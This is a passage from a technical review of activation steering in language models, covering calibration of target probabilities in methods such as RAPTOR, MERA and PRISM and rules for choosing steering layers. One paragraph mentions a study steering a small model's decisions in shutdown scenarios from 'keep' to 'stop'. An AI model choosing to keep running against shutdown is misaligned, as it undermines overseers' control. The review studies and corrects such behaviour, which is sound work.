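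Calibrating the classifier after training takes little compute. Platt scaling uses held-out examples to fit two numbers, a and c, so that sigmoid(a·g + c) matches the observed labels, where g is the original logit. Temperature scaling fits only a, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression to another model's predictions (*Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression*, 2024).

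Recalibration replaces w with a·w and b with a·b + c. This leaves the steering direction unchanged but can greatly change the magnitude. If recalibrating the classifier with weights of length 10 gave a = 0.1 and c = 0, its step in the example would grow from 2.9 to 11.2 units. RAPTOR has no recalibration step, so its target probabilities should not be read as frequencies.

Even if the classifier were well calibrated, a target of 0.1 would not mean that 10% of steered texts are toxic. Calibration is an average over activations that the model produces without steering. Steering shifts the activation of, say, a toxic text along one direction and leaves its components orthogonal to that direction unchanged. The result may differ considerably from unsteered activations that score 0.1, so the frequency of toxic text among those activations need not apply to steered text.

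### Extreme targets

Gao and colleagues steer toward probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.9999. Checking whether a classifier is calibrated at these extremes would take a very large dataset. If none of 300 texts scored near 0.0001 are toxic, the true share of toxic texts could still be as high as 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is a hundred times the stated probability. Ruling out a share above 0.0001 would take about 30,000 such texts, and datasets for concept classifiers are usually much smaller. Interpreting these targets as real probabilities therefore means assuming that the sigmoid has the right shape in a range where there is too little data to check it.

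Extreme targets can also push activations beyond the range of the training data. With weights of length 1, a probability of 0.0001 lies 9.2 units beyond the boundary. If the concept-free training examples lie at most 4 units beyond it, the rule moves activations more than twice as far out as the farthest example. With weights of length 10, the same target is only 0.9 units beyond the boundary, well inside the normal range. A user can't tell from the probability alone which case applies.

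A target taken from real activations would be easier to interpret. For instance, one could move each activation to the median logit of held-out examples without the concept. Multiplying the weights by 10 would also multiply that median by 10, so the distance would not change. The target probability would differ from layer to layer, but it would always correspond to a typical activation without the concept.

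### Standardising changes the direction

Training choices also affect the direction of w. Gao and colleagues standardise each coordinate before training and convert the weights back afterwards. If the classes overlap and there is no penalty, training finds the same boundary with or without standardisation.

Standardising the activations matters when the classifier is trained with a ridge penalty. A coordinate that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the logit, and the penalty barely shrinks small weights, so a classifier trained on raw activations favours high-variance coordinates. Standardising removes this advantage, but converting the weights back to raw units gives low-variance coordinates large weights. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5 and each gets a standardised weight of 1. Their raw weights are 0.1 and 2, so the concept activation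 vector points almost entirely along the second coordinate. A step of 2 units along the vector moves that coordinate by about four of its standard deviations.

Signals unrelated to the concept can also change the classifier's direction. Suppose a concept raises coordinate 1 and has no effect on coordinate 2, while text length raises both. A good classifier subtracts coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 to cancel the effect of length. This improves detection, but steering along that direction also changes coordinate 2, which the concept doesn't affect.

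Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this effect in image classifiers. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on a photograph, and compared activations with and without them to find each concept's true direction. In every convolutional layer of one network, on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than classifier weights were, although the classifier separated the images better. Scaling the features brought the classifier weights closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was still closer. Language models may behave differently, but this result could explain why classifiers in *AxBench* detected concepts well and steered poorly.

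### How stable the direction is

A direction that changes whenever a few training examples change is a poor basis for steering. Gao and colleagues measured how stable the directions were on three models and six datasets. At each layer, they trained 20 classifiers, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training and validation examples, and calculated the average absolute cosine between the resulting directions. A value of 1 means that all 20 directions lie along the same line.

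The table compares RAPTOR with four other methods, including GCS, which averages over several directions, and xRFM, which is nonlinear. It shows median stability over the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the corresponding angle, and accuracy over the full set of 36 combinations.

| Method | Average cosine | Angle | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.99 | 8° | 82.7% |
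| GCS | 0.95 | 18° | 84.9% |
| RAPTOR | 0.90 | 26° | 86.6% |
| Logistic regression, preset penalty | 0.81 | 36° | 83.6% |
| xRFM | 0.70 | 46° | 86.4% |

Tuning the penalty improved stability and accuracy compared with using a preset penalty. The difference of means was the least accurate classifier but gave the most stable direction. The xRFM figure is not strictly comparable with the others because xRFM's directions are in standardised coordinates, while the other methods' directions are in raw coordinates.

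The test is also lenient because any two of the 20 training sets share about four fifths of their examples. Two teams that each collected their own data for the same concept would probably get directions that differ more than those in the test.

More importantly for the minimal-change rule, the test doesn't measure the length of w. Gao and colleagues scale every direction to length one before comparing them, and RAPTOR picks a new λ in each run. The length could change severalfold while the direction barely changes, and the steering magnitudes would change with it. Calculating the steps for the same prompts with all 20 classifiers would show how much this matters.

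### Choosing the threshold by results

It makes sense to treat the target probability as a setting and choose the value that works best on examples where the outcome can be measured. The rule still adapts the step to each input. At a single layer, tuning the target also compensates for the length of w, because a more extreme target can offset longer weights.

Candidate target probabilities are better spaced evenly in logits, over a wide range, than evenly in probability. With weights of length 10, every target between 0.1 and 0.9 lies within a band 0.44 units wide, so ten evenly spaced probabilities would give nearly identical settings. Sharing one target across several layers is also a problem, because the weights differ in length between layers, so the same probability implies a different distance at each.

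The data used to choose these settings also matters. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) compared 160 configurations for steering a small model's decisions in shutdown scenarios from "keep" to "stop". It selected a classifier threshold of 0.45 and a cap on the steering strength because that configuration produced the intended changes without reversing other decisions or affecting unrelated tasks. But it made the selection on training data, where the best of 160 configurations will usually perform better than on new examples. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, instead picks each method's strength on held-out calibration data and keeps it fixed for all later tests.

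### MERA's calibration procedure

Hedström and colleagues also check whether the improvement could be luck. Their method, MERA, has a calibration set of questions not used to train the error predictor. They first measure the model's accuracy on this set without steering. Then they divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals to get candidate thresholds for the predicted error, and measure accuracy with steering at each threshold.

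A candidate passes only if its gain in accuracy exceeds a margin of

sqrt(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)),

where K is the number of candidates, N is the number of calibration questions and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. MERA uses the passing candidate with the largest gain. If none passes, it doesn't steer at all. Users can also demand a minimum gain on top of the margin, which Hedström and colleagues set to zero.

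The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent measurements is likely to differ from its true value. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one average will be far off by chance, so the formula splits the risk δ among all K candidates. With 10 candidates, 1,000 questions and a risk of 1 percent, the margin is 6.2 percentage points.

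However, the margin given by the formula appears to be too small by a factor of two. The proof assumes that each measurement lies between 0 and 1, which is true of accuracy, where each answer is either wrong (0) or right (1). But MERA applies the margin to the change in accuracy, which for each answer can be −1 (right to wrong), 0 (no change) or +1 (wrong to right). This range is twice as wide, and the margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the range. In the example, the margin should be 12.3 points.

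The actual calibration sets were smaller, with 250 questions for three tasks and 210 for the other two. The published formula gives margins of 12.3 points for 250 questions and 13.5 for 210, and the corrected formula gives 24.7 and 26.9. Few steering methods improve accuracy by that much.

In practice, the corrected margin is stricter than it needs to be, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which steering changes every answer. Suppose steering fixes 30 of 250 answers and spoils none. The 12-point gain falls short of even the published margin. But if steering were as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one, the chance that all 30 changes would be fixes is about one in a billion. A test that counts only the changed answers, such as McNemar's test, would detect gains like this.

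Hedström and colleagues suggest instead choosing the threshold on one part of the calibration set and confirming it on the rest. With Hoeffding's inequality and only 250 questions, an even split would not help, because the loss of data outweighs the benefit of having only one candidate to confirm. Confirming that candidate on 125 questions would need a margin of 14.6 points by the published formula.

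The guarantee covers accuracy on new questions drawn from the same source as the calibration set. It doesn't cover other tasks or the quality of free-form text.

### What MERA achieved

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The tasks were answering yes/no questions about financial headlines, detecting spam in text messages, judging the sentiment of financial texts, and answering two sets of multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, one high-school and one professional. They scored both the label the model gave the highest probability right after the prompt and the first valid label in the text it generated.

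MERA improved results in 24 of 60 combinations of model, task and scoring method, made no difference in 34, and caused a very small loss in two. The unsteered models often performed very poorly, which left much room to improve. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after steering when scored right after the prompt.

| Model | Yes/no | Spam | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 34 → 69 | 13 → 89 | 6 → 6 |
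| Llama, instruction-tuned | 44 → 69 | 89 → 89 | 24 → 24 |
| Gemma, base | 45 → 68 | 11 → 17 | 12 → 55 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 64 → 69 | 22 → 22 | 90 → 92 |
| Qwen, base | 36 → 66 | 36 → 89 | 36 → 36 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 33 → 69 | 11 → 89 | 7 → 72 |
| *Share of the commonest label* | *68* | *86* | *55* |

These gains look less impressive when compared with the last row. On the yes/no task, all six models end up between 66 and 69 percent, and always giving the most common answer would score about 68. On spam, the three large gains all end at 89 percent, close to the 86 percent share of the most common label. The simplest explanation is that steering mostly shifted the models toward one answer and did little to help them tell which answer was right. This is an inference, because Hedström and colleagues don't report how often the steered models gave each label. They ask whether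 steering would be more balanced if it were calibrated on F1 score, which is harder to raise by always choosing the most common label.

Some gains don't fit this explanation. Instruction-tuned Qwen rose from 7 to 72 percent on sentiment, well above the 55 percent share of the most common label. Instruction-tuned Llama rose from 20 to about 46 percent on high-school exam questions, where the most common answer accounts for 31 percent. But the Llama gain almost disappeared when the answer came from generated text, and most other results on the exam questions were zero.

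The baselines were less reliable. Adding "Think before you answer." to the prompt helped in some cases and hurt badly in others, as did adding a logistic classifier's weights without calibration. On spam, adding these weights raised the base Llama model's accuracy by 76 points under one scoring method and reduced it to zero under the other. Adding a difference of means or the error predictor's weights at their original length usually had little effect.

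These baselines did not use MERA's search for a good setting, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of adapting each step from the benefit of tuning on 250 labelled questions. A fixed coefficient tuned on the same questions would have been a fairer baseline.

Hedström and colleagues also applied their calibration to the logistic classifier. This calibrated version is the closest to the minimal-change rule with a target probability, and it produced no change in 54 of 60 cases. Abstaining this often made steering safer by preventing the large losses, but it also removed most of the large gains, including the 76 points on spam, so the calibrated version is not much use.

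The experiments also seem not to have applied the published margin strictly. Instruction-tuned Gemma already had 90 percent accuracy on sentiment, so it could gain at most 10 points, less than the required 12.3. MERA should therefore have abstained, unless the model's accuracy on the calibration questions was noticeably lower, but the paper reports a small gain. The paper's two results tables also disagree in places. For example, base Gemma's 6-point gain on spam appears as zero in the table of relative scores.

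### PRISM and a limit on lost accuracy

Hedström and colleagues warn that steering for one task could impair a model's other abilities, but their calibration doesn't check for this. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into the choice of steering strength. One aim is to reduce harmful tool calls, in which a model uses other software to carry out an unethical request, such as rejecting job applicants from poor neighbourhoods.

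They use a fixed coefficient for each model. To make coefficients comparable between models, they express them in multiples of the typical spread of activations along the steering direction. A coefficient of 4 moves an activation by four times that spread.

For each model, they try strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on 17 validation scenarios and count the tool calls that would change something in the outside world. They also run 86 legitimate tool-use tasks. A strength is admissible only if accuracy on these tasks falls by no more than five percentage points and the rates of malformed, cut-off, unreadable and visibly garbled output each rise by no more than five points.

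Bonás and colleagues first find the largest improvement among the admissible strengths. They then choose the smallest admissible strength whose improvement is within one standard error of that maximum, since a difference that small could be chance. If no admissible strength helps, they select zero.

The same procedure would work for target probabilities. One would test targets from mild to extreme, discard any that reduce accuracy elsewhere too much, and choose the mildest remaining target that performs about as well as the best. MERA's approach could also test whether the improvement is larger than expected by chance, which PRISM does not do.

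The table shows results for 40 test scenarios in five languages, with 800 responses per model. For the three larger models, Bonás and colleagues translated a direction found in a smaller model of the same family.

| Model | Selected strength | Harmful calls before | Harmful calls after | Change in tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 69.5% | 42.8% | −2.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 48.4% | 13.0% | 0.0 points |
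| Ministral 3 8B | 0.25 | 20.6% | 14.6% | −0.4 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | 1 | 18.6% | 10.9% | −0.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0 points |

The five-point accuracy limit amounts to only about four answers on 86 tasks, but it still held on 914 new tool-use tasks. The selected strengths differ across models by a factor of 16 even after adjusting for the spread of activations, so each model still needs its own tuning.

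The size of the reductions is less certain. Language models judged which calls were harmful, with no human check. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. The test scenarios had also appeared in earlier screening, so they were not completely new.

The selected strength was zero for both Qwen models because neither made a relevant tool call in 340 validation responses, so there was nothing for steering to reduce. In the test, they made harmful calls in 19 and 8 of 800 responses. A selected strength of zero can therefore mean either that steering doesn't help or that the validation set was too small to include the behaviour that steering was meant to reduce.

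## Choosing layers by classifier accuracy

A target probability determines how far to move an activation at a given layer, but it doesn't determine which layers to steer. Several methods choose layers by classifier accuracy. The minimal-change rule already needs a classifier at each layer where it acts, so measuring these accuracies takes little extra work.

### Selection rules in use

The simplest rule is to steer only at the layer with the most accurate classifier. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) uses a version that ranks layers by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. In four models, the layers with the highest AUC matched the regions where steering worked best.

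Accuracy on a limited test set is noisy, so the top layer may rank first because of what *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "one lucky spike". The paper's method steers at the three layers where accuracy increases most from the previous layer. If accuracy at layers 10 to 14 is 60, 75, 85, 86 and 88 percent, the single-layer rule picks layer 14 because it has the highest accuracy, but the two largest increases are at layers 11 and 12.

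Another common rule is to steer at every layer whose classifier scores above a threshold. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) requires an F1 score above 0.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that have the concept) and recall (the share of examples with the concept that get flagged). This threshold is lenient because flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples have the concept, and because the method computes the score on the same examples that produced the steering vector.

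*Selective Steering* (2026) instead steers only at layers where the two classes' average projections onto the steering direction have opposite signs. A layer can fail this test and still have a perfect classifier. For example, if one class projects to about 3 and the other to about 5, a classifier with a suitable offset b separates them, but both averages are positive.

The remaining option is to ignore accuracy and always steer at the middle layer or a band around it. This requires no data, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) calls it the standard heuristic. All of these rules choose the same layers for every input. *Where to Steer* (2026) argues that the best layer varies by input, and trains a predictor to choose it.

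### What the accuracy rule assumes

Choosing layers by accuracy rests on three premises:

1. High accuracy shows that the concept is present in the layer's activations.
2. The classifier's direction is one that the model itself uses.
3. Moving activations along that direction, at that layer, changes the output.

High classifier accuracy at a layer is direct evidence only that the concept is present there. For example, a classifier at layer 2 might recognise toxic prompts by their swear words, even if later layers use different information.

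An accuracy threshold also has a more modest justification that doesn't depend on these premises. The minimal-change rule calculates each step from the classifier's logit. If a layer's classifier performs no better than chance, its logit is unrelated to the concept, so the rule may steer a harmless prompt strongly and leave a toxic one unchanged. Excluding such layers makes sense even if accuracy can't predict where steering works best.

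### The evidence from GCAV and RAPTOR

The experiment behind GCAV's layer choice supports the accuracy rule. Zhang and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers at every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and measured their accuracy on additional test data. They then steered continuations of negative film reviews toward positive sentiment, using one of six bands of layers at a time (0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20, 20–25 and 25–30). The steering success rate peaked after layer 10 and then declined. From the fifth layer on, it roughly followed classifier accuracy.

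This evidence comes from one model, one task and six bands, and the match excludes the first band. With five bands left, the two rankings would have to agree perfectly to reach significance in a standard two-sided test at the 5 percent level. Both curves have a single peak, so any other measure that peaks in the same part of the network would match equally well. A fixed band slightly before the middle would have done about as well as the accuracy rule.

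Steering strength may also have differed between the bands. If all six shared a target probability, reaching it required steps of different sizes at different layers, which could explain some of the difference in success.

RAPTOR has an optional filter that skips a layer if its classifier's validation accuracy is below a threshold. Gao and colleagues used it in three of eight steering runs. In both runs on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements, a threshold of 0.7 left layers 9 to 26. In one of the two runs on film-review sentiment, a threshold of 0.8 left layers 3 to 26. The unfiltered runs used layers 1 to 26.

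In all eight runs, every steered activation reached its target probability. The algebra guarantees this with or without a filter, so these runs can't show whether filtering improves the text. Testing that would require two runs on the same concept and prompts, one with the filter and one without.

An accuracy threshold that suits one concept may not suit another. In RAPTOR's benchmark, the best layer's accuracy for hate speech was between 74 and 79 percent in all six models, so a threshold of 80 percent would probably leave no layers to steer. For statements about cities, even the average over all layers was between 88 and 97 percent, so the same threshold would exclude very few layers. Whether a text counts as hate speech is partly a matter of judgement, so the lower accuracy there may reflect disagreement about the labels more than the layers themselves.

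### Does high accuracy show that the concept is present?

Billa reports evidence against choosing layers by classifier accuracy. The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and prompts with one-word answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," (Thursday) or "Paris is the capital of" (France). Logistic classifiers scored above 93 percent in cross-validation at every layer for all five types of prompt, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

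Billa attributes this to the number of dimensions. With 2,304 of them, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups. That explains high accuracy on training data, but cross-validation tests the classifier on examples it hasn't seen, where a meaningless boundary would do no better than chance.

Unbalanced classes are a more likely explanation. The steering experiments contrasted prompts that have one particular answer with all the others, and the description suggests that the classifiers did the same. For sequences, the chosen answer was "November", which was correct for 10 of 433 prompts. A classifier that always predicted "no" would be 98 percent accurate on sequences, 90 percent on geography and 88 percent on arithmetic. An accuracy of 93 percent is therefore weak evidence that the concept is present.

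The wording of the prompts may also reveal the answer. If a list of months ends in "October", a classifier can learn to associate that word with "November" and so identify the answer from a layer's activations, even if the model has not computed it by that layer.

Averaging the accuracy on the two classes easily corrects for class imbalance, because a classifier that always predicts "no" then scores 50 percent. Wording that gives away the label is harder to correct for and requires test prompts whose surface features don't predict the label.

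### Does the model use the classifier's direction?

Billa proposes ranking layers by whether the model's own output step can already read the concept there. The logit lens, an existing interpretability tool, takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into vocabulary scores and applies it to an earlier layer's activation. (In its name, "logit" refers to these vocabulary scores and not to a classifier's score.)

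Linear accessibility, written A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the correct answer then gets the highest score of all tokens:

A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts where argmax(W · norm(h)) is the correct token.

Here h is the activation at layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling, and W is its output matrix. The measure needs no training. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so random guessing would score almost zero.

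A second measure, A_mlp, applies the same output step after a small trained neural network adds a correction to the activation. The probe gap is A_mlp − A_lin. A large gap means the trained network can recover the answer but the model's output step can't yet.

In Gemma 2 2B, linear accessibility was zero at layers 0 to 15 for all five prompt types and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. For three of the five, the trained network succeeded at much earlier layers.

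| Type of prompt | First layer with A_mlp above 50% | First layer with A_lin above 10% | Layers between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| Geography | 7 | 22 | 15 |
| Arithmetic | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| Opposites, plurals and past tenses | 19 | 18 | −1 |
| Analogies | 20 | 17 | −3 |

Billa interprets the long gaps as evidence that the early layers encode the concept nonlinearly. The measurements don't establish this, because the network is trained as well as nonlinear, and its training could also explain the gaps. The early layers might encode the concept linearly, but in a direction the output step doesn't use. The network also has about 2.4 million parameters, so it might have learned in its own training that Thursday follows Wednesday. Whichever explanation is right, a classifier's success at an early layer doesn't show that the output step can use the information the classifier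 detects.

To test whether linear accessibility predicts how well steering works, Billa added a difference-of-means vector at each layer and measured how much the probability of a chosen answer rose. Across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between accessibility and this rise was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the type of prompt. Both quantities increase with depth, which inflates the correlation. Controlling for layer number reduces it to 0.51 for all prompt types together, and for geography prompts it is no longer statistically significant.

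The next table shows how much the probability rises at the layer each rule selects. It covers the three types of prompt that have enough examples to test all the rules.

| Type of prompt | Best possible layer | Highest linear accessibility | Most accurate classifier | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
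| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.066 |

Choosing layers by classifier accuracy lost nearly all of the effect for sequences and more than half of it for geography, but little for arithmetic. Choosing by linear accessibility gave the best layer in all three cases, though always using the second-to-last layer did almost as well. For geography, this method gives the best layer only if the last layer is excluded from the search. Otherwise it gives the last layer, which produces only 0.1 percent of the best possible effect.

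Linear accessibility is also meant to predict which concepts can be steered at all. Billa built 25 pairs of answers, such as Europe/Asia and even/odd, with matching templates and equal numbers of prompts for each answer. Of these, 23 or 24 could be tested on each of five models. The rank correlation between a concept's peak accessibility and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 across the models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that score about zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was at least 0.84 on three models but only about 0.5 on the other two.

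The correlation fell to 0.18 (p = 0.54) when the comparison covered prompts with different formats and numbers of possible answers. Billa treats these differences as confounders, and the matched pairs do show an underlying relationship. But the concepts people want to steer usually differ in these ways, so a cutoff based on matched pairs may not work for them.

Even with matched prompts, there are exceptions such as the even-or-odd concept, which had a peak accessibility of 0.27 but barely responded to steering because its steering vector pointed at the wrong words. Applying the output step to the vector itself ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens.

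The biggest limitation of linear accessibility for concepts like toxicity and formality is that it requires a single correct next token, which these concepts don't have. Billa suggests extensions to longer text but has not tested them systematically.

### Does steering at the most accurate layer change the output?

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a linear classifier recognised emotions at every layer of three models that accept text, audio and images. They then steered at one layer at a time and used a separate emotion classifier to score the generated text. They set the steering vector's length to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, which makes the layers comparable.

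| Model | Layers | Most accurate layer | Most effective layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Layer numbers start at zero, so Qwen's most accurate layer is its last. The peaks in accuracy and steering are 7, 10 and 9 layers apart. The correlations are still positive, so more accurate layers tended to steer somewhat better. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count either a correlation below 0.30 or a distance of at least five layers as a mismatch, and only the distance met its criterion.

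Their headline figure, that steering in the middle of the network is 26 times as strong as at the most accurate layer, compares four middle layers with one layer. In Qwen, steering at layer 18 alone was about seven times as strong as at layer 27 alone. This ratio is imprecise because the effect at layer 27 was close to zero and the confidence intervals overlap.

Wang and colleagues recommend steering between about 50 and 75 percent of the way through the network, because the most effective layer fell roughly within that range in all three models. But the evidence from MiniCPM is weak. Steering it toward joy at four layers at once had no clear effect, so its peak at layer 19 may be mostly noise. The accuracy curve for Qwen measures how well classifiers trained on audio or images recognise emotions in text, and classifiers trained on text might peak at a different layer.

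In Qwen, the classifier reaches 95 percent of its peak accuracy at layer 20, which is also the most effective layer for steering. Picking the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy would therefore work for Qwen, but it would fail for MiniCPM, where accuracy peaks at layer 10, well before the most effective layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the earliest layer with the highest AUC only for detection and chooses its steering layers separately.

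To explain the mismatch, Wang and colleagues suggest that a good steering layer needs both a readable concept and enough layers after it to act on the change. In their model, steering strength at layer ℓ is proportional to

max(0, accuracy(ℓ) − θ) · max(0, L − ℓ − τ),

where L is the last layer and θ and τ are minimum values fitted to each model. The formula put the best layer exactly right for Qwen, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM. With two fitted numbers per model and one peak to predict, the two successes are weak support.

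Other experiments also give mixed results. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the classifiers were close to their most accurate at layer 9, but steering with their weights at that layer did not change the model's behaviour. The effect was visible at layer 9 but disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers preserved the effect through to the output.

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared classifier accuracy with the benefit of steering across layers of speech models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.004 for speaker sex or gender in Whisper. For speaker age in HuBERT, it was 0.64, and the two best layers were adjacent. Accuracy can therefore help in choosing a layer for one concept and model but not for another.

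Billa found that steering worked best near the end of the network, while Wang et al. and Zhang et al. found that it worked best nearer the middle. The difference may come from what they were steering. Making a single word more likely is easiest just before the model outputs it. Emotion and sentiment affect many word choices, so steering them may require more layers after the intervention to process the change. If so, no fixed band of layers will suit every kind of concept.

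### When most layers score near 100 percent

Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls on. Once nearly all examples are on the correct side, further separation between the classes barely changes accuracy.

Test sets for concept classifiers are also often small. Holding out a fifth of 100 prompt pairs leaves 40 test examples. If the classifier at every layer of a 32-layer model had a true accuracy of 95 percent, each would have a 13 percent chance of getting all 40 right. On average, about four layers would score 100 percent by luck, so choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy would be little better than choosing at random.

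Hundia and colleagues rank layers by a graded measure instead, the discriminability index d′. They project the training activations onto the difference of means and calculate

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / sqrt((s₁² + s₀²) / 2),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average projections of the two classes and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. It is the distance between the classes measured in units of their typical spread.

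If the projections in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, a boundary halfway between the two means has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), and the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 8 | 99.997% | almost 100% |

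A layer with a d′ of 8 separates the classes twice as widely as a layer with a d′ of 4, but its accuracy is only about two percentage points higher. AUC levels off even sooner, so using it in place of accuracy doesn't help.

Hundia and colleagues tested d′ on five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83 percent of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ raised this to 97 percent, with 15 steered runs instead of 110.

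For longer answers, the result depended on which activations they used to build the steering vector and calculate d′.

| Activations used | Top layer by d′ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The last row is a reason for caution about RAPTOR, which also summarises each text by its last token. But Hundia and colleagues steered with differences of means, so the result may not carry over to classifier weights.

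A high d′ can also come from overfitting, because the same examples determine both the direction and the score. In random data with 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance and 128 examples per class, d′ would be about 8 on the training examples, even if both classes had the same distribution. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the inflation should be much smaller. Calculating d′ on held-out examples would remove it.

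### Agreement at the end of the prompt

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, rank layers by how consistently a concept shifts the activations. For each concept, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 100 questions and five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction for the concept and one against it. They combined each pair with every question and subtracted the activations within each pair at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. This gives 500 difference vectors per layer.

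Prompt-boundary alignment is the average cosine between all pairs of these difference vectors. If the concept shifts the activation in the same direction for every question, alignment is close to 1. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, it is close to 0. With 500 vectors there are 124,750 pairs, but there is a shortcut. Scale each of the N vectors to length one and let m be their average. Then

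alignment = (N·‖m‖² − 1) / (N − 1).

For 500 vectors whose average has length 0.5, alignment is about 0.25.

Accuracy can be high even when alignment is low. Suppose a concept adds 1 to a coordinate that otherwise hardly varies, and also shifts other coordinates by large amounts that differ from question to question. A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate by using the first coordinate, while the large shifts in the others keep alignment low.

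Robertson and colleagues tested 20 concepts on three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. An automated search tried combinations of layer and coefficient, and a judge model rated the results. Searching all layers took an average of 13.7 trials to get within 5 percent of the best score found. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest alignment took 8.2 trials, about 40 percent fewer. The best score hardly changed on average.

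Any smaller search would produce some of that saving. Comparing against a search limited to 15 middle layers would show how much alignment contributes. In the smallest model, 15 layers is more than half the network, so the restriction excludes little. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it excludes 65 of 80 layers, and the saving was slightly larger, at 43 percent.

The restriction noticeably reduced steering quality in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by almost 11 points out of 100 in the worst case. This happened mainly when alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment during the response indicated different layers. Both can be measured before steering, and Robertson and colleagues widen the search when the layers differ.

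They also found that the best layers varied considerably between concepts. When a benchmark steers every concept at the same layer, a low score may mean only that the layer was wrong for that concept. They name *AxBench* as one such benchmark, and its low scores for classifier directions may partly reflect the choice of layer.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair test of selection rules would use the same steering vectors for all of them. Otherwise, a rule tested with difference-of-means vectors may beat one tested with classifier weights simply because its vectors steer better. The test would also scale the size of each push to the typical length of activations at that layer, as Wang and colleagues do. Giving every layer the same target probability doesn't scale the pushes this way.

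Each rule should choose the same number of layers and get the same number of tuning trials. The choice should use validation data, with results reported on separate test data, and only settings that keep the text fluent should count. The comparison should also include random layers and a fixed middle band, because a rule that can't beat them doesn't justify training classifiers.

Hundia and colleagues come closest. They tried the same five strengths at each of 22 layers, chose settings on validation data and, for longer answers, rejected any setting where more than a few of the 32 responses were not fluent. But they compared d′ only with the best layer in the full search, and their test sets contained just 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended prompts per behaviour. They could add classifier accuracy, random layers and a fixed band to the comparison without new steered runs, because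 the full search already includes results for every layer.

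## Applying the rule across layers and tokens

The minimal-change formula covers one activation at one layer. Most methods apply it at many layers, and often at every token the model generates, so each change alters the activations that later changes start from.

### One layer after another

Gao and colleagues set out the procedure as a loop from the lowest intervention layer to the highest. At each layer, it has these steps:

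1. Skip the layer if its classifier is less accurate than the chosen threshold.
2. Read the activation, including whatever earlier changes have done to it.
3. Compute the logit.
4. If the activation misses the target probability, move it just far enough to reach the target. Otherwise, leave it alone.
5. Pass the activation on to the next layer.

The whole loop fits into a single run of the model, because the step at layer 10 depends only on the activation at layer 10.

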